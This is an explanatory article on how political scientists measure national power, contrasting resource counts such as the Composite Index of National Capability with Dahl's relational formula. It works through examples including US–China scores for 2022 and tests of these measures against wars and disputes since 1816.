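# Resource-based and relational measures of power, from states to AI

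## Power as something held and power as an effect on others

Political scientists measure power in two main ways. A resource measure counts what an actor holds, such as people, territory, weapons, money or computing power. A relational measure estimates the actor's actual or potential effect on what another actor does. The two often agree, since rich and well-armed states often get their way, but they can also give different results. In January 1968 North Korean forces seized the *Pueblo*, a US Navy intelligence ship, and its crew. Although the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads and North Korea had none, the crew spent eleven months in captivity, until an American general signed an apology that he had repudiated aloud just before signing. The political scientist David Baldwin used the case in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) to argue that planes loaded with nuclear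 weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack and still be irrelevant to rescuing a ship at short notice.

### The elements of national power

Counting resources is the older approach to measuring power. Baldwin's later handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*, recounts that eighteenth-century writers thought they could measure a state's power by its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. The states with the most military power were the "Great Powers", and theories of the balance of power assumed that these factors could be added up. In the 1920s and 1930s, however, many international relations scholars, especially in America, ignored or vilified power. Baldwin's book, also titled *Power and International Relations*, covers this period.

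The best-known postwar list of the "elements of national power" is in *Politics Among Nations*, Hans Morgenthau's 1948 textbook. Morgenthau was a leading realist, and realists see international politics as a struggle for power among states. In later editions the list has nine entries: geography, natural resources, industrial capacity, military preparedness, population, national character, national morale, the quality of diplomacy and the quality of government.

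An analyst can put figures on perhaps half of these. National character and the quality of diplomacy have no unit of measurement, and even military preparedness includes leadership. Morgenthau also recognized that power depends on how a country uses its resources, and his entry on government deals with the balance between those resources and the country's policy. But all nine entries describe only the country whose power is being assessed, and an analyst can fill in nearly all of them without asking which other country it wants to influence, or about what.

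### Dahl's definition

Many scholars date the change to 1950, when the political scientist Harold Lasswell and the philosopher Abraham Kaplan published *Power and Society*. Lasswell and Kaplan argued that power rests on different bases in different settings, that each base works only for certain matters, and that earlier writers had muddled the concept by overlooking this. They also noticed that under Bertrand Russell's 1938 definition of power as the production of intended effects, a person could have power all alone. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz took up this point in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) and rejected Russell's usage, partly because it blurs power over people with power over matter. For example, a farmer who ploughs a field produces an intended effect without anyone obeying.

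In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl turned the relational idea into a formula: one actor has power over another if it can get the other to do something they "would not otherwise do". In Dahl's example, a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would keep to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he orders them to turn at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead, and they turn. Dahl confined the relation to human actors, but these could be individuals, groups, offices, governments or whole nations.

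To say how much power A has over B, Dahl compared two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Here w is something A might do, x is the response, and M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain long book over the holidays. A polite request from the teacher does not change that chance, so the teacher's power over Jones's holiday reading by polite request is zero. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

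Most cases are more complicated. Suppose a rich country, A, wants a poorer one, B, to vote for a resolution at the United Nations. The chance that B votes yes is 0.7 if A offers a loan and 0.4 if it doesn't, so M is 0.7 − 0.4, or 0.3. The table lists this result with three others for the same country and loan. All the numbers are invented.

| What A wants | From whom | Chance if A offers the loan | Chance if A does not | M |
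|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes vote at the UN | B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Closure of a third country's naval base | B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| A yes vote at the UN | C, which has oil money of its own | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| A yes vote at the UN | D, whose voters resent A | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

A's treasury is the same in every row, so a count of A's resources would give the same figure for all four, while M runs from moderate to zero to negative. Dahl allowed for negative values and called them negative power. In his example, a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the request prompts the boy, who would otherwise have stayed in, to go swimming. M can range from 1, where A always gets B to do what B would never otherwise have done, through 0, where B's behaviour is statistically independent of A's, to −1.

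Two further conditions guard against misjudging who has power over whom. A's action must come before B's response, and the two must be connected. The first condition can be hard to check, as Dahl showed with the question of who runs a company. He imagined a president whose every new policy wins instant compliance from the top officials. An investigation then finds that the head of the sales department had suggested each policy before the president announced it.

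### Scope, domain and base

The second row of the table differs from the first in scope, meaning the matters on which an actor has power. The third and fourth differ in domain, meaning the actors over whom it has power. Baldwin illustrates scope with Japan, which may have more influence on economic questions than on military ones, and North Korea, for which the reverse may be true. His example of domain is Russia, which influences fewer countries than the Soviet Union did. Other authors use these terms differently. In 1957, Dahl used "domain" for the source of an actor's power, and some recent writers use "domain" for the issue and "scope" for the range of actors.

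The base of power is the stock of resources an actor can use to change what others do. For an American president dealing with the Senate, Dahl listed patronage, the veto, influence with voters, and charm. He called the base inert because it changes nobody's behaviour until the president uses it, for example by promising a job or threatening a veto. He called these actions the means.

Dahl had some evidence that scope matters. He, James March and another colleague had ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy. The two rankings differed a good deal, which a single overall ranking would have hidden. Six senators, including Harry Byrd of Virginia, were in the top group on taxes and the bottom group on foreign policy. Only three were in the top group on both.

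There is also no sound way to add up results across scopes and domains. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon examination when they would rather have left for New York. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding that the two relationships were comparable. That decision depends on what the researcher wants to know and cannot be derived from the formula.

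Resources would be easier to add up if they were highly fungible, meaning that a resource useful for one purpose was about as useful for others. Money in a market economy is the standard example, since the same euro can buy a haircut or a book. Scholars dispute how far armies, oil or alliances resemble money in this respect. Baldwin considers their fungibility low, and this view is central to his explanation of what he named the paradox of unrealized power, the frequent failure of strong states to get their way.

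Harold and Margaret Sprout used the elements approach in a 1945 textbook, later repudiated it, and were among the first in international relations to call for the relational one. They proposed estimating a state's capabilities within a "policy-contingency framework", a statement of who is trying, or might try, to get whom to do what, and in what circumstances. The full version also covers the time, place and means. They held that an estimate means little without such a framework. Baldwin compares the analyst to someone judging whether an architect has enough materials, for which it helps to know first whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

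Assessing power within a specific framework need not make every case unique or prevent generalization. The Sprouts conceded that covering all states in all imaginable contingencies would take millions of combinations. But they argued that most of these, such as a military confrontation between Canada and the United States, are too remote to consider, and that excluding them leaves a manageable number. Frameworks can also be broad. "Deterring an attack on the homeland" covers many attackers and many years but is definite enough for an analyst to ask which weapons would help.

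### Resources, potential power and achieved control

People use the word "power" for at least three different quantities, and much argument comes from switching between them. Dahl's example of a president who wants the Senate to let a veto stand shows the difference. The first quantity is the resources the president holds, which include the right to nominate judges. The second is potential power. Dahl supposed that the chances are nine in ten that the Senate will let the veto stand if the president promises a judgeship to five key senators. If we also assume that the chances are six in ten without the promise, the president has potential power of 0.3 over the Senate on this matter, even before promising anything. The third is achieved control, which is the difference the president in fact made. It is zero if the president never made the promise, or if the senators would have let the veto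 stand without it.

A relational measure can describe the effects an actor could have on others as well as those it has already had, which is why Baldwin's chapter defines power as an "actual or potential" relationship. This is easy to miss because critics of resource counts often point to outcomes, which can suggest that the only alternative to counting tanks is waiting to see who wins.

Achieved control is hard to observe. Suppose A repeats the loan offer on a hundred similar occasions, and B votes yes about seventy times. B would have cast about forty of those yes votes without the offer, so the offers account for about thirty, assuming none of them led B to vote no when it would otherwise have voted yes. A's diplomats can report a success rate of 70 percent, but they achieved control in only about 30 percent of cases. A yes vote alone doesn't show whether the offer caused it.

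The Senate study ran into this difficulty. Dahl and his colleagues wanted to compare what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill with what it did when the senator stayed out of it. No record existed of who had worked for what, so they took each recorded vote as a sign of the senator's earlier efforts and compared bills that a senator supported with bills that the same senator opposed. Dahl called the flaw in this method the problem of the chameleon. A senator with no views who guesses which way the majority will go and votes with it would rank at the top, even though the Senate is influencing the senator.

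The subtraction can also understate A's power. B may vote yes before A does anything, because B expects trouble otherwise. The chance of a yes vote is then already high when A does nothing, so the difference is close to zero and A looks weak where its hold on B is strongest. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had described such behaviour in the 1930s as the "rule of anticipated reactions". To detect it, the analyst has to ask what B would do if A had no means of causing trouble, which is harder to answer than what B would do if A did nothing.

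### The exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy

Philosophers have named two of these confusions. Anthony Kenny observed in 1975 that people tend to reduce a power either to its exercise or to its vehicle, the thing that gives rise to it. He charged Hume with the first error and Descartes with the second. Peter Morriss built on the distinction in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). Nicholas Kitchen's *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies it to how governments rank one another.

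The exercise fallacy is mistaking power for its successful use. Kitchen gives the example of the Vietnam War. Few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it failed to get what it wanted. Power is a capacity, so a single failure or lucky success does not show whether an actor has it. The vehicle fallacy is mistaking power for the things that produce it. Kitchen compares these to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on their weight, habits and company. Soldiers and money likewise make certain effects more likely in certain dealings with certain people.

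Steven Lukes also uses Vietnam in *Power: A Radical View* (2005), but to illustrate the opposite error. He says the war showed that military superiority "is not the same as having power". Both points can be right, and together they show that the outcome alone settles little. Kitchen's point is the shakier one. He says that the United States was not the less powerful side even "in that particular relationship", but it is hard to see what supports this claim except the American advantage in aircraft, men and money, which are again vehicles of power. Whether Washington had much potential power to make Hanoi give up the South also depended on Hanoi.

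Lukes accuses Dahl and others of the exercise fallacy, saying they equated power with winning decisions. The charge fits Dahl's Senate rankings, which he based entirely on past votes. It fits his formula less well, because the formula measures what would happen, such as the chance that Jones would read the book if his teacher threatened to fail him. A teacher who never threatens anyone can still have power by that measure.

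Keith Dowding's *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) argues that measuring power by resources does not commit the vehicle fallacy if the measurement is itself relational. The power of money depends on how much other people have. A million dollars gives its owner more power in a town where nobody else has a thousand than at an auction full of billionaires. This correction is fair, and it favours shares and ratios over raw totals, but it is incomplete. A state's share of the world's warships shows how it compares with rivals who also use warships. It shows little about the state's power over a government that does not care about warships.

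### The appeal of each measure

Resource measures survive this criticism because they are convenient, which matters a lot to governments that have to plan. An analyst can count tanks before a war but can observe achieved control only afterwards, and Kitchen remarks that knowing who was powerful is less useful in practice than knowing who is. Counts also let researchers compare many countries over long periods, as they need to do when they study the balance of power. People like rankings too, though Kitchen likens national rankings to a fitness tracker that reduces health to a step count, so that the wearer gets a clear score and stops thinking about what being healthy means.

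Resource-based measures are convenient, but they can rise without any gain in power. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians revised the way they calculated gross domestic product (GDP), which raised the figure by 89 percent. Any formula based mainly on GDP would have shown Nigeria's power almost doubling. Defence spending, another common measure, rises with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption.

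Relational measures are attractive because they are closer to what people want to know when they ask about power. Lukes cites a remark by the political theorist Brian Barry that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. An agency offering bribes cares about who can get a law passed or a shipment stopped. A list of the richest families is useful to it only if wealth gives people that ability in that country.

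Dahl's formula does not cover everything people mean by power. In *Power in International Politics* (2005), Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall count it as one of four forms, which they call compulsory power, the direct control of one actor by another. Institutional power works indirectly, through the rules of institutions, such as rules on who may take part in a debate. Structural power lies in positions that exist only in relation to each other, such as employer and worker. Productive power lies in the shared ideas that make some kinds of actor possible, as talk of human rights made the human rights activist possible. Barnett and Duvall fault Baldwin for relying on Dahl's version, which in their view cannot capture power that no single actor possesses or controls. The last two forms are therefore hard to measure with Dahl's formula, because there may be no A whose action an analyst could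 put into it.

Dahl expected the study of resources to remain as indispensable as it had been, but he treated a comparison of two actors' power bases as evidence for inferring what responses each could get, not as a comparison of their power itself. People making the comparison would care little about the bases if they could learn about the responses more directly. The quality of the inference depends on which resources are counted. Studies of war most often use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), a state's average share of the world total on six material indicators.

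## The Composite Index of National Capability

J. David Singer, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, founded the Correlates of War Project in 1963 to use statistics to study the causes of war. Theorists had long disagreed about which distribution of power among the great powers keeps the peace. Some said rough equality does, because nothing restrains a state that is far stronger than the rest. Others said a clear leader does, because weaker states can see that they would lose, while equality lets both sides hope to win. To test these claims, Singer needed a yearly figure for each major power's strength, going back as far as the records allowed.

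Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced their index in a 1972 article on capability and major-power war between 1820 and 1965. They wanted to know how the distribution of capability affected the amount of war, so the individual scores were mainly a means to an overall figure. James Ray and Singer set out the usual way of calculating that figure in 1973:

CON = √[(Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

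Here n is the number of major powers, s is each power's share of their combined capabilities, and Σs² is the sum of the squared shares. CON is 0 if all powers have equal shares and 1 if one power holds all the capabilities. Five powers with shares of 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 percent give a CON of about 0.32. CON doesn't show which power is strongest or what any of them wants.

The 1972 results supported both sides of the dispute. A higher concentration of capability was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, used the project's data to distinguish two kinds of bipolarity. When two states held most of the capability, the wars that broke out tended to be smaller, but when alliances clustered into two blocs, war was more likely to begin. Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha (2014), in *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict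 Propensity of the International System*, counted new violent disputes between 1949 and 2000. Shifts in the concentration of capability were associated with more disputes, but the association nearly disappeared once they controlled for how far trade, democracy and shared organizations divided states into separate groups.

### The six indicators

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the codebook for the index, defines power relationally, as a nation's ability to "exercise and resist influence". It treats material capabilities as one of several things that power depends on. The index covers only these capabilities, with two demographic indicators (total population and urban population), two industrial ones (iron and steel production and energy consumption) and two military ones (spending and personnel).

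The project chose indicators that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as in recent decades. This ruled out many modern statistics, such as national income. Simon Kuznets did not produce the first official American estimates until 1934.

Singer's team also left out geography, although they thought it clearly mattered. An island is harder to invade than a landlocked country, and a state with many neighbours has more potential disputes. They reasoned that such facts concern the relationship between particular states and so can't be part of a score for one state alone. They left out the quality of political institutions and the competence of leaders because these affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities.

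For each state and year, the calculation is:

CINC = (TP + UP + IS + EC + MS + MP) / 6

The index averages a state's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. In the codebook's example, a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 scores 0.031. A state would score 1 only if it had the entire world total of all six. The highest score on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a guide to the data for users of a statistics package.

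About one state-year in six lacks at least one of the six figures, in which case the project averages the others. If its largest share were missing, the state in the example would score 0.022 instead of 0.031.

The counting rules also affect the scores. The personnel figure covers regular troops under the national government on 1 January. It leaves out reserves, frontier guards and militias, even for countries that rely on a militia, such as Switzerland. The project counts military spending in pounds up to 1913 and in dollars after that, so exchange rates affect the shares.

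### The United States and China in 2022

The table works through the calculation for 2022, the last year in the current version of the dataset. Its results approximate the official scores because it uses rounded shares from public statistics, such as those of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for military spending and the World Steel Association for steel. It also counts as urban everyone who lives in a town or city, whereas version 5.0 of the dataset, for the years from 2002, counts only residents of cities with at least 300,000 people. In each row, the last two columns show each country's average with that row left out. All figures are percentages.

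| Indicator | US share | China's share | US average without it | China's average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 4 | 18 | 14.4 | 24.6 |
| Urban population | 6 | 20 | 14.0 | 24.2 |
| Iron and steel production | 4 | 54 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| Energy consumption | 16 | 26 | 12.0 | 23.0 |
| Military spending | 39 | 13 | 7.4 | 25.6 |
| Military personnel | 7 | 10 | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| **Average of all six** | **12.7** | **23.5** | | |

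The United States scores about 0.127 on the index and China about 0.235. China stays ahead whichever single indicator is dropped, but without steel its lead shrinks from about 11 percentage points to 3. Without steel and either population figure, the two countries are practically level. Without steel and both population figures, the United States leads by 20.7 percent to 16.3 percent.

The two scores are also made up very differently. Military spending accounts for about half of the American score, and steel accounts for nearly two fifths of the Chinese one. The index gives a tonne of steel the same weight whether it is used in an apartment block or a warship.

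A single indicator can greatly change a country's score. Version 3.0 of the data contained a typing error that gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting it cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05, according to the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*. The error had also inflated the world total, which slightly lowered every other country's share of military personnel that year.

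### China's first place since 1995

*Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) points out that China overtakes the United States in 1995 in version 5.0 of the data. At the time, the US Navy had a dozen aircraft carriers, and China did not commission its first until 2012. The United States also had more than ten times as many nuclear attack submarines. It had thousands of F-15, F-16 and F/A-18 fighters, while China's only comparable aircraft were some Su-27s it had recently begun buying from Russia.

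The index takes no account of these differences except through military spending, which is a sixth of the score. A conscript with an old rifle adds as much to the personnel figure as a submarine officer. The index also uses gross totals, so a large population raises a country's score even if most of what people produce goes on feeding them. Moyer and colleagues say the main criticism of the index is the weight it gives to iron and steel, since a state no longer needs to make its own steel to project power abroad.

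The political scientist Phil Arena similarly complained that the index gives too much weight to raw materials and ignores the quality of armed forces. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva took up his complaint. Its author granted that ranking China first might be correct in one sense, because the United States might be unable to conquer China in a total war, but did not find this sense particularly useful.

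This concession suggests that it is better to judge the ranking against a particular purpose than by whether it looks right. In March 1996, while China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two carrier groups to the area. The United States was plainly stronger at operating a fleet there, so the ranking was misleading for that purpose. If the purpose had been to occupy the Chinese mainland, China's population would have mattered a great deal and the American lead in carriers much less. The index gives each country the same score for both purposes.

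The Soviet Union is the other standard example. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the index "grossly exaggerates" Soviet capability before 1990, mainly because the Soviet government put so much of the country's output into the military. The paper treats the country's later collapse as confirmation, but the collapse is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The Soviet tanks and soldiers existed, and a state can have the strength to overrun its neighbours and still fall apart at home. The collapse does show that a high score is a poor guide to whether a government will survive.

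A country's score can also change when the country itself has not. Cranmer and colleagues note that the number of states rose from 72 in 1949 to 191 in 2000. When a colony becomes independent, its people and factories enter the world total. Suppose the recorded world total is 1,000 million tonnes of steel, of which one country makes 100 million, and new states then add 250 million tonnes to the record. The country's share falls from 10 to 8 percent, though it makes as much steel as before. For this reason Fisunoglu and colleagues advise against using the index for comparisons over long periods, even though long coverage is one of its main attractions.

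### The choice of weights

Any index that combines several indicators has to weight them, and a simple average is also a choice of weights. Singer's team gave each of the six indicators equal weight. Two of them are population counts, so population has a third of the total weight. According to the codebook, it is sometimes questionable to assume that equal values add equally to capability in different countries, but the project was not ready to take on the questions that different weights would raise.

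The usual defence is that the weights hardly matter. Fisunoglu and colleagues, otherwise severe critics of the index, cite Melvin Small and Singer's 1982 finding that changing the weights makes no meaningful difference, and Charles Doran's later finding that adding nuclear weapons as a seventh indicator changes little. This is plausible for the dataset as a whole. Large countries tend to have more of everything than small ones, so almost any weights will rank India above Belgium.

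The choice of weights matters more when two large countries have opposite strengths. With the rounded figures for 2022, the United States would overtake China if military spending counted for a little over 41 percent of the score and the other five indicators shared the rest equally. If steel were also dropped, about 28 percent would be enough. Either weight could be reasonable for comparing armed forces, but both would be odd for judging which country could replace its losses in a ten-year war.

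Moyer and colleagues explain that researchers cannot choose weights for a general index of power the usual way, by checking which ones best match the thing being measured. That would require a database of every occasion on which one state changed another's behaviour. None exists, and they think none could, because it would have to include what each government wanted and what it would otherwise have done. Kitchen goes further and argues that there is no common standard for comparing different resources, so the choice of what to count and how to weight it is essentially arbitrary. Researchers often check the result by whether it looks plausible, which he calls a "smell test".

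The test is circular if the aim is to find out who is powerful. Moyer and colleagues reject China's first place in 1995 partly because experts at the time regarded the United States as the only superpower. They were probably right to trust the experts, but if an index is judged by whether it matches expert opinion, it can't be an independent check on that opinion.

### Ray Cline's formula

Ray Cline, a former head of analysis at the CIA, tried to include what Singer's team had left out. In *World Power Assessment* (1975), Cline proposed this formula for a state's power as others perceive it:

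P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

C is "critical mass", meaning population and territory. E is economic capability and M is military capability. S is strategic purpose, or how coherent and well directed the state's aims are, and W is the will to pursue them. An analyst can mostly count what is in the first bracket, but has to use judgment for the second, which multiplies everything in the first.

Cline's formula gave the United States 35 units and the Soviet Union 67.5. Even if the two countries had been equal in population, territory, wealth and arms, the Soviet Union would have needed almost twice the American score for strategy and will to produce that gap. For example, 50 × 0.7 for the United States and 45 × 1.5 for the Soviet Union would give these totals, and the United States would then have about half the power of its rival despite being ahead on everything countable.

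Strategy and will plausibly matter, since a state that has no idea what it wants, or that gives up at the first loss, will get less out of its army than one that is clear and determined. But will is always the will to do something in particular. In 1975 few Americans wanted to send troops back to Vietnam, but it doesn't follow that they would have been unwilling to defend Alaska. A single figure for W has to cover both cases, so whoever chooses it must have some contests in mind and decide how much each counts. An analyst thinking about wars in distant countries will give the United States a lower figure than one thinking about an attack on American soil.

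The score for strategy has the same problem, because a plan can only be good or bad for some purpose. Under the Sprouts' policy-contingency framework, the analyst has to state that purpose. Cline's formula depends on it too, but the reader sees only the resulting number. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the Soviet Union and still score it differently because they had imagined different conflicts.

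Because the formula multiplies its two brackets, these judgments matter more for the strongest states. Raising W by 0.1 adds 5 units to the score of a country whose first bracket totals 50, but only half a unit if the first bracket totals 5. The formula is therefore most sensitive to opinion in comparisons between superpowers, which are the comparisons that interest readers most.

Singer's index avoids this problem by leaving out strategy and will. As a result, it treats a well-led army and a badly led one as equal if they have the same size and cost.

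### Uses and misuses of the index

The index is still the standard measure in its field. *National Material Capabilities* is now in version 7.0, which covers 1816 to 2022 and includes the six raw figures as well as the scores. John Chin of Carnegie Mellon University will host the data from version 8, according to the Correlates of War Project's announcement, *(NMC) Data v7 Available, New Data Host*. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online course on conflict research, reports about 1,200 Google Scholar results for "CINC score" from 2000 to 2025 and says it is hard to name a study of conflict that doesn't use the index.

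Singer's index is popular for good reasons. It gives a score for nearly every state and year, using one published rule. Anyone who dislikes the weights can download the six indicators and choose different weights, or leave out steel. This openness helped with the Russian typing error, since the project could name the faulty entry, correct it and report the effect. Readers cannot check Cline's scores for national will in this way.

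A broad index can also be better than a single figure. Moyer and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which produces less than a tenth of one percent of the world's output. Judging by GDP alone, the United States could ignore it, but it has a large army and nuclear weapons. The Composite Index includes the army but not the nuclear weapons. Moyer and colleagues accept that any such index misses political will, norms and non-state actors, but defend it as a way to show the large, slow shifts that form the background to particular disputes.

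Even when the index is used for its original purpose, its results need careful interpretation. *The Balance of Power and War* uses it to test whether power differences lead to conflict, and reports two results that its author considers contradictory. The stronger a country was relative to another, the more likely it was to start a confrontation, but pairs of countries with a large power gap were less likely to have a confrontation at all. These results can both be true if very unequal pairs seldom fight, but the stronger side usually starts the fights they do have. Differences in CINC scores barely changed the predicted chance of a confrontation, however.

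The more serious misuse, which Kitchen calls a category mistake, is to read a score as a state's general ability to impose its will. Scholars designed such indices to find patterns in how major powers balance against each other and go to war, and in that work an error about one country may matter little. But a neighbour's rank or share of world steel production is unlikely to help a foreign minister predict whether it will give way over a fishing dispute.

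When readers of Duck of Minerva objected that Arena's alternative measure ignored nuclear weapons, Arena was less worried that a measure might be incomplete than that it might distort the answer to the question at hand. If governments would use nuclear weapons only to survive, leaving them out does little harm to a comparison of how well states can coerce each other over smaller matters, but it would ruin a comparison of how well they can resist conquest.

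The Correlates of War Project's codebook describes the six indicators as an attempt to capture what scholars agree are the main components of capability. It says they are not an attempt to build the best predictor of who wins in "diplomacy, crisis, or war". It treats the link between capability and success as a question for research, and adds that evidence was mounting that the two "differ in important ways".

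## Tests of resource measures against wars and disputes since 1816

If resources produce power, the side with more of them should usually win. Political scientists have tested this on two centuries of conflicts. The simplest test is to compare the two sides' resource scores before each conflict and count how often the higher-scoring side won. When every conflict has two sides and a clear winner, random guessing would be right about half the time, so a useful measure has to do noticeably better than that.

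Most tests use two lists from the Correlates of War Project. The list of wars between states has about a hundred entries, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The list of militarized disputes has more than two thousand, because it includes any case in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, including some in which a state only seized a fishing boat.

### Net resources

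In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that most researchers are wrong to measure power with gross indicators such as GDP and the Composite Index. These do not subtract what a country has to spend on producing its output and on feeding, policing and defending its people. Layne's introduction to *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of Beckley's book on the same theme, describes his method as a balance sheet in which net resources are assets minus liabilities.

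Nobody has the data to draw up such a balance sheet for every country since 1816. Beckley therefore uses a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. GDP represents the size of a country's resources, and GDP per person represents how efficiently it uses them. If Y is GDP and N is population, the proxy equals Y²/N. If two countries have the same GDP but one has twice the population, the more populous country gets half the other's score.

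Britain's nineteenth-century rivalry with China, one of Beckley's examples, shows how much this can matter. The table uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in 1990 dollars.

| Year | GDP, China | GDP, Britain | GDP per person, China | GDP per person, Britain | Ahead on GDP | Ahead on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | $229 billion | $36 billion | $600 | $1,706 | China, 6.3 to 1 | China, 2.2 to 1 |
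| 1870 | $190 billion | $100 billion | $530 | $3,190 | China, 1.9 to 1 | Britain, 3.2 to 1 |

China had the larger economy throughout, but Britain won the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60. It gained Hong Kong and access to Chinese ports, and in 1860 British and French troops entered Beijing. The demands of internal security help to explain China's defeats. The Qing dynasty nominally had about 800,000 soldiers, but most of them were scattered in garrisons and did police work, and from 1850 the government was also fighting the Taiping Rebellion, in which some 20 million people died. The proxy fits the later part of the rivalry better than the start, because China was still well ahead on it in 1820, nineteen years before the first war.

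Beckley also tested the proxy on the wars and disputes of the past two centuries, since one rivalry is weak evidence. It picked the winner more often than gross measures did, by 8 to 10 percentage points for wars and 6 points for disputes. This is a real improvement from one simple change, but the proxy and the gross measures still pick the same side in most wars, because the side with more gross resources usually has more net resources too.

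In 2020, Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz introduced Surplus Domestic Product, which is GDP minus the cost of keeping the whole population at subsistence level. It subtracts costs directly, whereas Beckley's proxy adjusts for them by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. Suppose two countries each produce $100 billion a year, one with 20 million people and the other with 50 million. Beckley's proxy puts the less populous country ahead by 2.5 to 1. If subsistence costs $1,000 per person, the surpluses are $80 billion and $50 billion, or 1.6 to 1. If both economies then grow tenfold while their populations stay the same, the proxy still gives 2.5 to 1, but the surpluses are almost level at $980 billion and $950 billion.

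The two measures therefore disagree most about large countries that are no longer poor. Beckley's proxy makes sense for them if the cost of pensions, hospitals and police rises with income, as it often does. Surplus Domestic Product makes more sense for judging what a government could take from its people in an emergency, when it can cut pensions but still has to feed everyone.

Today the choice of measure matters most for China. The Composite Index gives China nearly twice the American score for 2022. Beckley's proxy, calculated from World Bank figures for the same year, puts the United States ahead by about three to one if GDP is adjusted for price differences between the two countries, and by more than eight to one at market exchange rates. Beckley's book relies on this gap to predict that the United States will remain the only superpower for decades.

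The reviewers that Layne introduces mostly welcomed the focus on costs, but one of them, Emma Ashford, warned that every such measure is imperfect. She said, for example, that the share of GDP a country spends on defence reveals little about what its forces can do. Beckley does not rely on the proxy alone either. To judge whether China could conquer Taiwan, he looked at China's long borders, its wary neighbours and the weapons those neighbours had bought, and concluded that the military balance in East Asia was weighted against China. For Ashford, this finding mattered mainly because it meant that America's allies in the region could stop China on their own. No one could have learned this from either country's total score, because it depends on what China would be trying to do and against whom.

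### Predicting disputes from the capability ratio

Studies of conflict usually compare two countries by their capability ratio, which is one country's score on the Composite Index divided by the sum of both scores. With the approximate scores for 2022, China's ratio against the United States is 0.235 / (0.235 + 0.127), or 0.65. Hundreds of studies use this ratio, often just to control for power in research on other subjects, such as democracy or trade.

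Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes and found it "barely better than random guessing". Their test differed from Beckley's, in which gross measures did only 6 points worse than net resources on disputes, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Carroll and Kenkel counted a stalemate as a third possible outcome, and many disputes end without either side giving way.

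Suppose that out of 100 disputes, 70 end in stalemate, the stronger side wins 18 and the weaker side wins 12. A researcher who looks only at disputes with a winner will find that the stronger side won 60 percent of them. But someone forecasting all 100 does best by always predicting a stalemate, and learning which side is stronger does not change that forecast. The ratio of the two sides' resources can therefore contain some information about who will win and still be of little help in predicting how a dispute will end.

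Carroll and Kenkel then used the same underlying data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score. The capability ratio averages each country's six indicators before comparing the two countries. Carroll and Kenkel instead trained several machine-learning models on the separate indicators to find the combinations that best predicted past outcomes. One model might, for example, give military spending more weight when the opponent has a small population.

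Kenkel and Carroll list the steps of the construction in *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*. They filled in missing figures by multiple imputation, which produces several versions of the dataset with different plausible values in the gaps. They trained the models on each version and combined the models into an ensemble, which takes a weighted average of their forecasts. For any two countries in a given year, the ensemble gives the chance that each would win a dispute and the chance that neither would.

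The new score improved predictions about ten times as much as the capability ratio did. The ratio's improvement was very small, so the new score can still get many forecasts wrong, but the result shows that the six indicators contain much more information about disputes than the usual way of combining them captures. Two indices can rank countries almost identically and both predict disputes poorly, so the usual defence of equal weights, that other weights produce similar rankings, does not help here.

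The better score changed some conclusions about the causes of conflict. In 2008, William Reed and colleagues studied how conflict depends on the balance of power and on how two states divide benefits such as territory. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with their own score and found, contrary to the original study, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the smaller share of benefits was much stronger than the other. This makes sense, because a strong state with little to lose has a reason to demand more and the means to back up the demand. They also reran 18 other analyses that used the capability ratio as a control, and the new score usually improved the fit, including on data that had not been used to estimate the models.

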